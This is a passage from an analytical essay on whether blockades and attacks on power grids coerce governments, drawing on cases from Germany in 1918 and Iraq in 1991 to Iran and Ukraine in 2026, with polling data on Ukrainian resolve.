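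These figures refute the claim that German reports of hunger were mere propaganda, but they don't show how much of the hunger the Allied navies caused. Kramer thinks Germany's loss of farm labour and horses and its poor distribution of food probably caused more of it. Much of what Germans called the blockade was also enemy countries refusing to sell to them. The British Empire alone had supplied almost half of Germany's imported oil-seeds. These causes are hard to separate, however, because a poor harvest does far more damage to a country that cannot make up the difference with imports.

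Whether hunger ended the war is also disputed. An essay in the Dublin Review of Books argues that the blockade aimed to break German morale and, after a slow start, succeeded. The historian Niall Ferguson, whom Cox quotes, calls the idea that Germany was starved into defeat "almost certainly wrong". Kramer agrees and argues that civilian morale played no part in the high command's decision to stop fighting.

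The timing supports Kramer's view. Food was scarcest in the winter of 1916–17, and Germany fought on for almost two more years. By 1918 the blockade was almost complete, yet Germans were eating somewhat better. On 29 September 1918 General Ludendorff told the Kaiser that the front would soon collapse, and Germany asked for an armistice several weeks before revolution broke out at home. Because the defeat had begun on the battlefield, German generals later had an obvious reason to blame the home front.

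But economic warfare had helped cause that defeat. The army was running short of petrol, lubricants and rubber. In mid-October one of its commanders, Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, expected the air force to stop flying within two months if Germany lost its Romanian oil. The blockade therefore seems to have contributed more by denying the army supplies than by punishing civilians.

Hunger had a more direct effect on German policy after the armistice. The Allies kept the blockade in place and refused to send food until Germany handed over its merchant ships for their use. Germany refused for two months, then agreed on 14 March 1919, when its government feared food riots. The demand was limited, and Germany could no longer resume the war. Germany signed the peace treaty in June while the blockade was still partly in force, but the Allies were also threatening to invade. Pape's definition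 of coercion would exclude both concessions because Germany had already lost.

### The U-boat campaign of 1917

Germany tried to starve Britain in turn. Admiral Henning von Holtzendorff, the chief of the naval staff, calculated that submarines could sink 600,000 tons of shipping a month and frighten away two-fifths of neutral ships. He predicted that this would cut traffic to Britain by 39 percent in five months, and that hunger, high prices and riots would force the government to ask for peace.

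Germany sank almost exactly as much shipping as Holtzendorff had predicted. After the campaign began on 1 February 1917, it sank an average of 630,000 tons a month for four months and 506,000 tons a month for the next two. In April the head of the Royal Navy, Admiral John Jellicoe, thought Germany was winning.

But Holtzendorff had underestimated how Britain would respond. The navy began to escort merchant ships in convoys, and 99.1 percent of the 16,693 ships that sailed in them to or from Britain arrived safely. Farmers ploughed more land for grain and potatoes, the government rationed food, and bakers replaced some of their wheat with other ingredients. Britain could also buy North American grain on credit. In November the German general Wilhelm Groener wrote that the British and French had more guns and munitions than ever.

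Germany's campaign to starve Britain also helped bring the United States into the war in April 1917. The US government then placed an almost total embargo on trade with the Netherlands, and in 1918 Dutch food exports to Germany dwindled to nothing, which made Germany's own food shortage worse.

### Operation Starvation

Japan was more vulnerable to blockade than Britain or Germany. It needed ships to import oil, iron ore, coal and much of its food, and to move goods between its own islands. By early 1945 American submarines had sunk much of its merchant fleet. The surviving ships kept mainly to the Inland Sea and the Sea of Japan, where submarines had more trouble reaching them.

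On 27 March 1945 B-29 bombers began dropping mines into those waters by parachute, starting with the Shimonoseki Strait, the main western entrance to the Inland Sea. The Americans called the campaign Operation Starvation. A passing ship's magnetism, noise or effect on water pressure set off the mines. Some mines let several ships go by before they exploded, so the Japanese could not assume a channel was safe just because their minesweepers had crossed it.

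By August the bombers had laid 12,135 mines in about 1,530 flights, and the mines had sunk or damaged 670 ships totalling 1.25 million tons. Traffic through the port of Kobe fell from 320,000 tons in March to 44,000 in July. The Americans lost 15 bombers in the mining, which took less than 6 percent of the flights by their B-29 force in the Marianas. The same force put far more effort into burning Japan's cities. American bombers dropped 104,000 tons of bombs on 66 urban areas during the war.

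That comparison somewhat overstates the mines' effect, because submarines had begun cutting off Japan's shipping before the mines were laid. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey attributed 55 percent of the merchant tonnage Japan lost during the war to submarines and 9 percent to mines. Japan's imports of bulk goods had already halved, from 20 million tons in 1941 to 10 million in 1944, before bombers laid any mines around the home islands. In the first half of 1945, imports were only 2.7 million tons. The average diet fell from about 2,000 calories a day before the war to 1,680 in the summer of 1945.

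The Survey judged that even if no bomb had fallen on a city or factory, the loss of imports would have left Japanese war production 40 to 50 percent below its 1944 peak by August 1945. It thought the Americans should have started mining earlier and sent more aircraft against shipping. The evidence that blockade can stop an economy is convincing, but it remains unknown whether Japan's leaders would have surrendered when theirs stopped, because the atomic bombs and the Soviet attack came first.

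### The American blockade of Iran in 2026

The most recent large blockade is still going on. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz to most shipping. Before the war, about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil and a fifth of its liquefied natural gas passed through the strait. Talks after an April ceasefire failed, and on 13 April the US Navy began turning back ships bound to or from Iranian ports. The Pentagon estimated that Iran had lost $4.8 billion in oil revenue by 1 May, though at least 26 ships got past the US blockade in its first week.

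On 17 June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum to end the war and reopen the strait, and the US Navy lifted the blockade the next day. The deal is the best evidence so far that the blockade worked, but it was an exchange, because the United States also needed the strait open. The deal lasted less than a month. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US CENTCOM renews blockade on Strait of Hormuz*, Washington first tried limited strikes around the strait to make Iran back down, then renewed the blockade on 14 July.

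The second blockade has hurt Iran more. In August the governor of Iran's central bank said that oil exports had effectively stopped, and by September inflation had reached 70 percent. In late November a dollar cost 3 million rials, a record low for the currency, according to Naharnet's *War-weary Iranians face cuts in electricity, heating gas and even bread* (2026), an Associated Press story. The state planned to cap how much bread people could buy. Iran could still sell some goods abroad, including to Russia across the Caspian Sea and to Iraq by land, and in November the United States set up a task force to close such routes.

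Tehran also began losing electricity for two hours at a time, three times a week. Figures in The Levant Files' *Iran Rations Power, Bread and Medicine as the US Blockade Tightens* (2026) suggest that damage to gas plants caused this, rather than the blockade. Gas generates about 86 percent of Iran's electricity. Attacks early in the war damaged four gas processing plants and removed 230 million cubic metres of daily capacity, of which Iran had restored about 100 million. The 130 million still missing equals the whole increase in the expected winter shortfall, from about 300 million cubic metres a day in earlier years to 430 million. The blockade may have slowed repairs by keeping out spare parts, but Iran would probably have had power cuts without it.

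The hardship had not yet produced much organised pressure on the government. Economic distress had set off huge protests in January and February, which ended after thousands of people died and security forces arrested many more. By late November truck drivers were threatening to strike and scattered groups were protesting over low wages, but Naharnet described these protests as apolitical. People were afraid to give reporters their names. The anniversary of the January protests may show whether organised pressure remains weak.

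Unlike Germany in 1918, Iran can harm the blockading country immediately. Press TV's *Iran turns Strait of Hormuz into Washington’s biggest dilemma* (2026) calls the strait Iran's most significant lever of pressure. It also links the war as a whole to soaring energy prices and to the Republicans' defeat in the American midterm elections. Press TV is Iranian state media and has strong reason to exaggerate this harm, but its account shows what Tehran is relying on.

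By early December Iran had accepted no new agreement, was still restricting traffic through the strait, and was demanding that Washington meet seven conditions for ending the war. The United States had not lifted the blockade, and Khalil (2026) reported in *The Iran Blockade Moved From Warning to Enforcement This Week* that President Trump had put off a decision on Iran until January. After nearly five months, the second blockade had done severe economic damage but had not produced a settlement. Five months is too short a time to call it a failure.

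### Gaza, 2023 to 2025

Israel controlled nearly everything that entered Gaza, so it could restrict supplies more tightly than a naval blockade can. On 9 October 2023, two days after Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took some 250 hostages, Israel announced a complete siege. Ministers said it would last until the hostages were free. Under American pressure, Israel let in the first aid trucks on 21 October, when Hamas still held almost all the hostages. During a truce in November, 105 hostages were freed in return for the release of Palestinian prisoners and more aid.

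On 2 March 2025 Israel stopped all supplies again, this time to make Hamas extend a second ceasefire on new terms. Hamas refused, though in May it released one Israeli-American soldier in what it called a gesture to Washington. Israel resumed limited deliveries a week later. In August a UN-backed panel of food experts confirmed famine in and around Gaza City. In October, without having agreed to disarm, Hamas released the last 20 living hostages under a ceasefire that also freed almost 2,000 Palestinians, pulled Israeli troops partway back and promised more aid.

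Israel's government credits military pressure for the releases. It denies that it starved civilians and says it restricted aid because Hamas was stealing it. Critics, including many aid agencies, say the restrictions mainly hurt civilians who had no control over Hamas, and give more credit to American, Qatari, Egyptian and Turkish mediation. The restrictions may have made aid a more valuable offer in negotiations. But the total cut-off in the spring of 2025 did not get Hamas to accept Israel's terms, and by the October deal Israel was letting in more food and attacking Gaza City, so hunger alone cannot explain the releases.

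## Destroying a national power grid: Iraq in 1991

A blockade may need years to stop an economy, but bombers can stop much of one in a few nights by cutting off its electricity. The Air Corps Tactical School had imagined doing this to New York. American aircraft did it to North Korea in 1952, and an American-led coalition did it to Iraq in January 1991. Iraq's government outlasted the blackout, a crushing military defeat, two uprisings and twelve years of sanctions.

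### How a grid fails and recovers

In a power station, steam, burning gas or falling water turns a turbine, which drives a generator. Transformers beside the station raise the voltage so that the power can travel long distances over high-voltage lines. Near a city, other transformers lower the voltage, and local wires carry the power to homes and factories. Operators in control rooms balance supply against use and can bring in power from elsewhere when a station fails. But if several large stations fail at once, the extra load can make the remaining equipment fail too.

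Factories, trains, traffic lights and refrigerators stop without power. Hospitals can use generators while they have fuel. The greatest danger to health is dirty drinking water, because water and sewage systems need power for their pumps and treatment plants.

Repair time depends mainly on what has broken. According to Griffith's *Strategic Attack of National Electrical Systems* (1994), crews can replace fallen wires quickly, and small local transformers are fairly interchangeable. Manufacturers usually build the big transformers at power stations to order, so there are few spares. They are also hard to move, and at the time the United States had only 13 of the special railway wagons that carry the largest ones. Repairs to generators and turbines take even longer. After the Second World War, analysts found that German power stations that had lost over half their generating capacity stayed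 shut much longer than those with slightly less damage.

A government can ration the power it has left. The armed forces are among the first to receive it, and they need little. The US Defense Department used only about 1 percent of US electricity, much of it for heating and air conditioning, and army field units bring their own generators. Civilians therefore bear most of a power shortage, as they do a food shortage under blockade.

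### North Korea's hydroelectric plants, 1952

By early 1952 the armies in Korea had reached a stalemate and truce talks were dragging on. American aircraft had stopped about 95 percent of the communist armies' supplies, but the other 5 percent was enough to build up stocks behind a front that hardly moved. Air Force planners therefore proposed "air pressure", which meant destroying valuable targets. They hoped this would make the war more damaging to North Korea and the states that supplied it.

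In four days from 23 June 1952, American aircraft wrecked 11 of North Korea's 13 hydroelectric plants and cut its power supply by 90 percent. The whole country was dark for two weeks. The largest plant, Suiho, also supplied Manchuria, in northeast China, which American bombers were not allowed to attack. The region lost 23 percent of the electricity it needed that year, and 30 of its 51 important industries missed their production targets.

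China and the Soviet Union immediately sent technicians to repair the plants. North Korean factories staggered their shifts and bought small generators. The army hardly suffered, because most of its equipment came from abroad. In Britain, the press and the Labour Party protested that the raids might wreck the truce talks, while members of the US Congress asked why nobody had bombed the plants earlier. The war went on for another 13 months, and Griffith concludes that the raids failed in their main purpose.

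### Iraq loses its power

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and the coalition began bombing on 17 January 1991. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), planners expected a sudden blackout to disrupt Iraq's air defences, telephones and chemical and biological weapons plants. Some also hoped that darkness in Baghdad would weaken Saddam Hussein's control over the population and help bring down the regime. Others at the Air Force's planning office in Washington doubted this, arguing that Iraqi farmers still ploughed by hand and would hardly notice a blackout. Their opponents replied that oil money had made city people dependent on electricity.

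Iraq could in principle generate about 9,500 megawatts and had never needed more than 5,160, so it could have lost almost half its capacity without rationing power. The coalition hit 11 power stations and seven transformer stations in the first two days. Engineers shut down other equipment to protect it. The manager at Nasiriyah disconnected an 840-megawatt station on 19 January, although it could still have generated power. Central and southern Iraq were largely dark within days, while towns in the north had power for longer. Almost 88 percent of Iraq's capacity was eventually unavailable, and the rest could probably supply only local users. The attacks on the grid took about 215 flights, roughly 1 percent of those flown by American aircraft in the war.

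The coalition did more lasting damage than it intended. President George H. W. Bush wanted Iraq to recover quickly after the war, so pilots were supposed to hit transformers and switching equipment and spare the generators. But the written guidance did not reach all the units until early February, and bombs struck boilers and generator halls about as often as transformers.

Any military benefit is much harder to find. The Iraqi army in Kuwait was dug in, had enough diesel for weeks of fighting, and suffered mainly from bombs dropped directly on it. The U.S. Air Force researchers found no hard evidence that the blackout had hampered Iraq's leaders or changed popular attitudes, though they had no access to Iraqi records. The Air Force historian Richard Davis, in a passage reposted by the Danish Peace Academy, says the blackout disrupted air defence and the daily work of government. This is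 plausible for the first few days, before officials had adjusted to generators.

Griffith saw some of the results as a prisoner. Iraq had shot down his aircraft on 19 January and held him in Baghdad for about six weeks. Most of the places he was taken to had no electricity, but an underground military intelligence building always had light, heat and a working kitchen. In contrast, surgeons in Baghdad could not at first operate on another American prisoner, the army doctor Rhonda Cornum, because they had no power.

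Analysts had expected repairs to Baghdad's main power station to take two years. By mid-1992 it was reportedly running at 90 percent of its pre-war capacity, and the city got through a very hot summer without a blackout. A Washington Institute analysis says that the restored supply was sufficient partly because much of Iraq's heavy industry was idle, and that the sewage system still did not work properly. The rest of the country did less well. *Expanding Access to Electricity*, by the American aid agency USAID, says that in 2002 Baghdad had power almost continuously while other areas had it for three to six hours a day. USAID had an interest in making its own later work look good, but the pattern fits a government that put its capital first.

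### Why the uprisings failed

The air planners assumed that Saddam would not survive a decisive defeat, and that the coalition could then help a new government repair the grid. Saddam nearly did fall in March 1991. Soldiers retreating from Kuwait started a revolt in Basra that spread across the mainly Shiite south, and Kurds rebelled in the north. At the height of the uprisings, the government had lost control of 14 of Iraq's 18 provinces.

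Saddam's government survived because it still had loyal troops and its opponents had little outside help. Much of the Republican Guard, his best-equipped force, had escaped destruction in the war. The ceasefire terms let Iraq fly helicopters, which it used against the rebels. Bush had publicly urged Iraqis to overthrow Saddam, but coalition forces did not intervene when the Guard crushed the revolt in the south. The coalition did protect the Kurds, sending troops and aircraft after hundreds of thousands had fled towards Turkey and Iran. Saddam later withdrew his army from three northern provinces, which became self-governing.

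Defeat in Kuwait probably did more than the blackout to start these revolts. They began among beaten soldiers, and Baghdad, which had also lost its electricity, stayed mostly quiet. Air strikes on Iraq's leaders and communications may also have contributed by weakening the regime's control. But a few weeks after the country lost almost 90 percent of its generating capacity, the government could still organise a military campaign against its own population.

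Hardship afterwards also made people more dependent on the state, as it had in bombed German cities. The government distributed rations through about 40,000 shopkeepers, and the rations supplied about 60 percent of a family's calories. Anyone thinking of rebelling had to consider how their family would eat.

### What sanctions obtained

The United Nations had banned almost all trade with Iraq in August 1990, but the ban did not get Iraq out of Kuwait before the war. Afterwards the UN kept the ban in place and demanded that Iraq give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles.

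Iraq made substantial concessions. It let in inspectors, who destroyed large stocks of weapons, and in 1994 it recognised Kuwait's independence and border. After the 2003 invasion, American-led search teams found no remaining stockpiles. Sanctions, inspections and the threat of more bombing all contributed, and nobody can cleanly separate their effects. But Iraq also hid documents, obstructed inspectors and stopped cooperating with them in 1998, and sanctions never removed Saddam.

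Bush said in 1991 that he did not want to lift sanctions while Saddam was in power, and in 1997 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected the argument that they should end if Iraq complied on weapons. By Pape's rule, Saddam had little reason to disarm, because the sanctions were going to continue anyway.

The regime could also wait. In April 1995 the UN offered to let Iraq sell oil to buy food and medicine. Negotiations with Saddam's government were so slow that the first food did not arrive until March 1997, according to the UN Office of the Iraq Programme's *Oil-for-Food Programme Background Brief*. Meanwhile the government got better at evading the sanctions.

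### How many people died

Greenpeace estimated that coalition bombs killed about 2,300 Iraqi civilians, few compared with earlier bombing campaigns. The larger dispute is about deaths from disease and hunger afterwards. The blackout, sanctions, uprisings and flight of refugees came within a few months of each other, so even an accurate count of these deaths would not show how many the blackout caused.

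In March 1991 a UN mission described conditions in Iraq as "near apocalyptic", according to Musings on Iraq's *The 1991 Gulf War* (2016). A Harvard team visited hospitals, power stations and water plants in late April and early May, and reported sharp increases in gastroenteritis, cholera, typhoid and malnutrition among children. From this short visit, the team projected that at least 170,000 children under five would die in the coming year from the delayed effects of the crisis.

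The International Study Team surveyed about 9,000 households across Iraq in August and September 1991. The women interviewed reported 16,076 births since January 1985 and 768 child deaths. The team estimated that deaths before the age of five had risen from 43 per 1,000 births in 1985–1990 to 128 in the first eight months of 1991, which amounted to about 46,900 extra deaths. The increase was greatest in the Kurdish north. The team's summary, CESR's *Health and Welfare in Iraq after the Gulf Crisis* (1991), attributed the increase to a combination of causes, including dirty water and shortages of food and medicine. Many reported deaths had no date, and mothers may have left out some of the earlier ones, which would exaggerate the increase.

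Greenpeace's William Arkin used the survey to argue that the bombing of the grid had contributed to between 70,000 and 90,000 deaths by the end of 1991. Griffith thought this too high. He calculated that 70,000 deaths would be 388 per 100,000 Iraqis, almost 20 times Japan's death rate from dysentery and typhoid in 1944. The comparison is weak, because his own figures for the two diseases add up to about 35 per 100,000, a ratio of about 11, and Iraqis also died of other causes. Later surveys gave better reasons to doubt Arkin's estimate.

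The most famous figure came from a 1999 survey by Unicef, the UN children's agency. The survey covered 24,000 households in central and southern Iraq, where child mortality appeared to have risen from 56 per 1,000 births in 1984–1989 to 131 in 1994–1999. Unicef's director said that 500,000 fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if the improvement of the 1980s had continued. Opponents of sanctions cited the survey, and Tony Blair later used its death rate to defend the 2003 invasion. An independent panel had found nothing wrong with the survey, but Saddam's government had supplied the interviewers.

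Dyson and Cetorelli (2017), in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, compared Unicef's survey with three others from 2004, 2006 and 2011. These used women's reports of when each child was born and, if the child had died, when. Researchers can reconstruct death rates for earlier years from such reports, so the later surveys covered the same period as Unicef's. None showed a huge, lasting increase in child mortality after 1990, and all three put it at around 40 per 1,000 in 1995–2000. The organisers of the 2004 survey had suspected that mothers were leaving out deaths and sent interviewers back to every household, but the rates remained surprisingly low.

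Dyson and Cetorelli concluded that Saddam's government had rigged the 1999 results to get sanctions lifted, either during the interviews or when officials entered the data. A smaller survey in Baghdad in 1995, also with government interviewers, had led to an estimate of 567,000 child deaths, but when researchers returned with outside supervisors, families did not confirm many of the deaths they had supposedly reported. *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*, a reply by the campaign group GICJ, recalls Iraqis holding funerals for children almost daily. That is compatible with both the higher and lower death rates, since tens of thousands of Iraqi children were dying each year even at the lower one.

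The later surveys show a slight rise in child mortality in 1991. Iraq had roughly 650,000 births a year, so an increase of 10 deaths per 1,000 births would mean about 6,500 more dead children. The blackout probably contributed to some of these deaths, but the claim that bombing and sanctions killed half a million children has lost its main evidence.

### Griffith's comparison

Griffith compared the attacks on North Korea and Iraq with those on North Vietnam. In each case the United States destroyed between 85 and just over 90 percent of the country's generating capacity. He examined four reasons for attacking electric power: to lower civilian morale, make the war more damaging to leaders, weaken the armed forces directly and reduce war production. He concluded that only reducing war production justified such attacks, and only in a long war against a country that makes its own weapons and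 has no outside help. North Korea and North Vietnam had outside help, and the war with Iraq was too short for lost production to matter.

This is a small sample, and all three countries used far less electricity per person than the United States. Griffith quotes a journalist who visited Hanoi and observed that the Vietnamese had lived with candles and oil lamps for years. A long blackout might affect a society more if it depends on electricity for almost everything, so Serbia in 1999 and Ukraine since 2022 are closer tests.

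## Russia's attacks on Ukraine's power grid since 2022

Ukraine is a much closer test than Iraq of what long blackouts do to a modern society. Most Ukrainians live in cities, many of them in tall apartment blocks where the lifts, taps and radiators stop without electricity. In a hard winter, the temperature in Kyiv can fall to −20°C. Russian hackers caused short blackouts in 2015 and 2016, and since its full-scale invasion in February 2022, Russia has attacked the power system with missiles and drones. Ukraine was still fighting in early December 2026, at the start of the fifth winter under attack, when most regions had electricity for only part of the day.

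### From substations to boilers

On 10 October 2022 Russia fired missiles at cities across Ukraine, aiming many of them at power plants and substations. That winter it concentrated on the high-voltage substations, whose transformers link the power stations to the cities. On 23 November the damage forced every nuclear plant under Ukrainian control to disconnect from the grid, and most of the country lost power for hours. UN monitors counted more than 100 civilian deaths from that winter's attacks, and the average household spent about five weeks in total without electricity. Ukraine still repaired enough of the grid to resume exporting electricity in April 2023.

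Russia hit the grid much less in the second winter. Then, in March 2024, it began attacking the power stations themselves, which take longer to repair. *The War on the Grid* (Global Rift, 2026), a blog history of the campaign, cites UN monitors who recorded nine waves of attacks by the end of August. These destroyed about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, roughly half of what Ukraine needs in winter. By June, 73 percent of the thermal generating units were out of operation, and some cities had blackouts of 12 hours or more a day. The attacks killed at least 18 civilians, compared with about 12,000 killed in the whole war by the end of the year. The figure of 18 leaves out anyone who died later because heating or medical care failed.

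The third winter was mild, and Ukraine got through it with fewer power cuts than officials had feared. In autumn 2025 Russia changed its tactics again. The Warsaw research centre OSW (2025) observed that Russia was concentrating its drones and missiles on one city or plant at a time, which made air defence less effective. Russia was also shifting its attacks from the well-protected main substations to regional ones and to gas production.

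Gas matters because most Ukrainian cities heat their apartment blocks with hot water piped from central boilers. The boilers burn gas, and the pumps need electricity. If the water stops moving in a hard frost, it can freeze and burst the pipes, so homes may stay cold long after the power returns.

On 30 October 2025 Russia struck four large power plants in one night. After an attack on 9 January 2026, about 6,000 apartment blocks in Kyiv, half the total, lost heating. That month President Zelensky said Ukraine could generate about 11 gigawatts of the 18 it needed. Many Ukrainians described the winter as the harshest they could remember, according to Amnesty International's *Mine is half-trouble only*. In *'Kyiv is not ready for this'*, Doluda (2026) interviewed a woman whose mother had gone almost six weeks without heating and had no hot water until summer.

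### The fifth winter

Aris (2026), in *Putin's winter campaign to freeze Ukraine into submission is already underway*, dates the start of Russia's next campaign to the end of July, compared with September the year before. By late November Ukraine's energy ministry had counted more than 1,000 strikes since September, according to ABC News' *Russian attacks on Ukraine's energy grid intensify ahead of winter* (2026).

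On 13 October one attack badly damaged 26 energy sites and left at least 600,000 people without power. On 3 November Russia launched 289 drones, 59 cruise missiles and 17 ballistic missiles. *Russia hits substation critical for nuclear power plant* (Culverwell, 2026) called this the biggest attack on Ukraine's energy system that year. It stopped three thermal power plants and hit a substation that the Khmelnytskyi nuclear plant needs to run safely. Attacks on such substations can reduce Ukraine's nuclear power supply without damaging a reactor, because a plant has to cut its output when the grid can't carry it. Reactors also need outside electricity to stay cool after they shut down.

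Kyiv is especially exposed. NV's *Why autumn Russian strikes are already cutting power, subway runs, and water* (2026) cites experts who said Russia had destroyed all the generating capacity inside the city, so its power now has to come through substations that Russia is also attacking. Harasym (2026) collected answers from 170 Kyiv readers for *A 20-kilogram scooter on the 12th floor*, and they described power returning briefly and then going off for 12 hours or longer. These readers chose to respond, so they may have had worse outages than most. One man told Doluda that he had waited more than four hours outside his mother's building for the lift to work. She was 86, had a broken foot and lived on the 13th floor.

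On 2 December the northern city of Chernihiv lost all power and Kyiv stopped its trams and trolleybuses, though the metro kept running, according to h.ua's *Знеструмлення у восьми областях і аварійні відключення в Києві* (2026). Three days later Russia hit gas facilities in three regions. The national grid had not collapsed, and most regions were still cutting power on a schedule.

### Repair, imports and rationing

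Like Iraq, Ukraine started the war with more generating capacity than it needed. Demand then fell as factories closed and millions of people left, so the grid could lose many plants before homes lost power. Ukraine also had help that Iraq lacked. In March 2022 it connected its grid to continental Europe's, and by the winter of 2024–25 it could import about 2.1 gigawatts. European countries sent transformers and other equipment, and Lithuania took apart a disused power station and shipped it to Ukraine.

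Grid operators ration whatever power remains. Suppose that users want 18 gigawatts, domestic plants supply 11 and imports add 2. Hospitals, water pumps and other essential services take 3 gigawatts without interruption, which leaves 10 for everyone else, who want 15. Operators can cover the shortfall by switching off each district in turn for eight hours a day. Hospitals, shops and apartment blocks fill some of the gaps with generators and batteries.

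Such a timetable works only if the wires can deliver the power. A city that loses its main substations may lose power even when electricity is available elsewhere, and extra imports won't help until crews repair the connection. This is probably why some Kyiv residents face much longer cuts than a national shortage alone would require. In November 2026 Zelensky accused Russia of trying to cut off the Odesa and Dnipropetrovsk regions from supply altogether, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Zelenskyy reveals new tactics Russia adopts in its war against Ukraine*.

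Ukraine's repair crews work fast. They restored power to almost 15 million customers in November, though that figure must count many homes more than once (h.ua, *Понад 40 російських ударів по енергетиці за три дні зими*, 2026). But Russia keeps hitting the same places. *Russia cuts power to more than 203,000 families around Kyiv* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that strikes damaged ten of one company's facilities around the capital in a week and that repairs took four days. At that rate, about six facilities would be out of service at any moment, even if crews could start on every repair immediately. That number would double if Russia doubled its strikes or repairs took twice as long.

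Russia also attacks repair crews. On 2 December a strike in Kyiv killed three energy workers, and ten others were in hospital there and in two other regions, according to h.ua's *Атаки на енергетику* (2026). Air-raid alerts stop repairs even when nothing lands nearby. Large transformers are hard to replace, as Griffith found in 1994, and Ukraine had shielded only a third of them by mid-November.

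Ukraine's air defence has become less reliable because Russia has new drones. *The winter war* (Popova, 2026) reports that Ukraine's small mobile units shoot down 95 to 99 percent of ordinary Shaheds, the propeller-driven attack drones Russia has used since 2022, but 40 to 60 percent at best of the faster jet-powered version. Ukraine began using faster interceptor drones in September, so that rate may rise.

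### What Ukrainians tell pollsters

The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) regularly asks Ukrainians how much longer they are ready to endure the war. In March 2025, 54 percent answered "as long as necessary". In a poll of about 1,000 people conducted from 23 to 29 January 2026, when much of Kyiv was without heating, 65 percent did. In the same poll, 40 percent would have accepted giving Russia all of Donbas, the mostly occupied eastern region, in return for security guarantees. Many Ukrainians were evidently ready to endure a long war but would also have taken a deal if they thought it would hold.

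In the next cold season, the share of Ukrainians ready to endure the war as long as necessary fell to 55 percent, from 62 or 63 percent in October. *Opinions and views of Ukrainians on issues of war and peace* (Grushetskyi, 2026) reports this result from a KIIS telephone poll of 1,026 adults between 21 November and 2 December. Each poll had a margin of error of about 4 points, so chance alone would rarely produce a drop that large. But most of those who changed their answer seem to have become undecided. The share who would endure only a few months to half a year rose from 21 to 24 percent, which could easily be chance, and support for giving up Donbas was 33 percent, compared with 35 percent in October.

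The poll can't show how much of this drop the blackouts caused. Grushetskyi suggests that Russian attacks on civilians, politics at home and abroad, and the cold and power cuts may all have contributed. Readiness to endure fell from 76 to 63 percent in Kyiv but rose from 47 or 48 to 56 percent in the east, according to h.ua's *Готовність терпіти війну знизилася до 55%* (2026). KIIS probably reached only about a hundred people in Kyiv, so even a 13-point drop there might be chance. The national figure had been slightly lower, at 54 percent, in March 2025, after a much easier winter. The United States had just suspended and resumed its military aid, which may have worried people more than power cuts did.

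An experiment in the same poll suggests that people's willingness to give up land depends heavily on whether they trust the security guarantees. KIIS read each person one of three versions of a deal over Donbas. In the basic version, Ukraine withdrew in return for unspecified guarantees, and 61 percent rejected it outright. When the guarantees were limited and came only after the withdrawal, 75 percent rejected it. When Western troops arrived before the withdrawal with a duty to repel any new Russian attack, 51 percent rejected the deal and 42 percent would have accepted it. Only 320 to 355 people heard each version, so the margin of error was 7 points, but the gap between the last two versions was 24 points. More bombing does little to overcome this kind of resistance, because people doubt that giving up land would make them safe.

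Wartime polls have other weaknesses. KIIS doesn't survey people in occupied areas or those who have left the country since the invasion, and by 2024 about 6.5 million refugees were abroad. Those who stayed may be more determined than those who left. People in a blackout may have a dead battery or no phone signal, and some may hesitate to tell a stranger that they want to give in. Still, unlike the Survey's interviews in Germany, KIIS's interviews take place during the attacks.

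Public opinion also has more influence on policy in Ukraine than it had in Nazi Germany or Saddam's Iraq. Zelensky has said that any compromise with Russia would need a referendum, so if bombing persuaded most Ukrainians to accept Russia's terms, they could vote for those terms.

### Whether the strikes change minds

Comparing polls over time can't separate the effect of bombing from the effects of other events between the polls. Three studies have tried to address this by comparing people who had different experiences of the war.

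Getmansky, Grushetsky and colleagues (2025), in *Red lines versus negotiables*, surveyed Ukrainians twice in July 2022 and again in May 2023, reaching about 2,000 people through online panels and 3,000 by telephone. In the July 2022 surveys, people who had come under gunfire, gone to a bomb shelter or seen others injured were somewhat more open to certain concessions, such as a smaller army or staying out of the European Union. By May 2023, support for a negotiated settlement had fallen, especially among people who had lost friends or relatives.

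This early softening came before Russia's campaign against the grid, so it is weak evidence about the effect of blackouts. The later hardening may also have had causes other than violence. Between the surveys, Ukraine's army retook Kherson and most of the occupied Kharkiv region, and Getmansky and colleagues found that optimism about the war was also associated with less support for a settlement. People may have become less willing to concede because they thought success, the p(B) in Pape's rule, was more likely.

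A second approach uses the chance timing of strikes. In *Bombing to Lose*, a 2026 conference paper, Kyzym combined 14 rounds of national surveys with the locations of air strikes on civilian infrastructure. In places that Russia hit while a survey was under way, Kyzym compared people interviewed before the strike with people interviewed after it. If the timing was accidental, the two groups should otherwise be similar. Those interviewed after a strike were slightly less willing to give up territory, but Kyzym called the result tentative. The comparison could be biased if the worst-affected people were less likely to answer because they were busy finding shelter or had no power.

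In *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?*, Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon (2026) tested whether people weigh the harm of fighting against the gains. In December 2024 and January 2025 they interviewed 2,580 Ukrainians in person and asked them to choose between pairs of war strategies. The strategies varied randomly in how much land Ukraine gave up, who governed it, how many people died and how likely a nuclear strike was. Half the participants saw strategies with much heavier losses, up to 160,000 military deaths in a year instead of 24,000 in three months, but they chose nearly the same way as the other half.

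Respondents still firmly rejected any outcome with a Russian-controlled government. They were less opposed to neutrality or giving up territory than in a similar study in July 2022, though most of that opposition remained. The change was no greater in places that had seen more violence. Increasing the harm expected from resistance hardly affected their answers, which fits poorly with Pape's rule if the rule is read as a description of how ordinary people think. However, respondents were choosing between strategies on a tablet, which is much easier than living with the consequences.

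Getmansky and colleagues' early results point in the opposite direction from Kyzym's. The early results covered a few months of 2022 and many kinds of violence, while Kyzym looked only at air strikes and pooled many surveys, so both could be right. None of the three studies found that violence made people much more willing to submit.

All three studies are weaker evidence about the effect of power cuts. When Russia hits a substation, homes many miles away lose power, but a study that measures distance from the explosion counts the people in them as unaffected. The Survey's comparison of German towns had a similar weakness. The studies are therefore stronger evidence against the idea that nearby explosions make people give in than against the idea that several winters of blackouts could wear down a whole country.

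### What else Russia may gain

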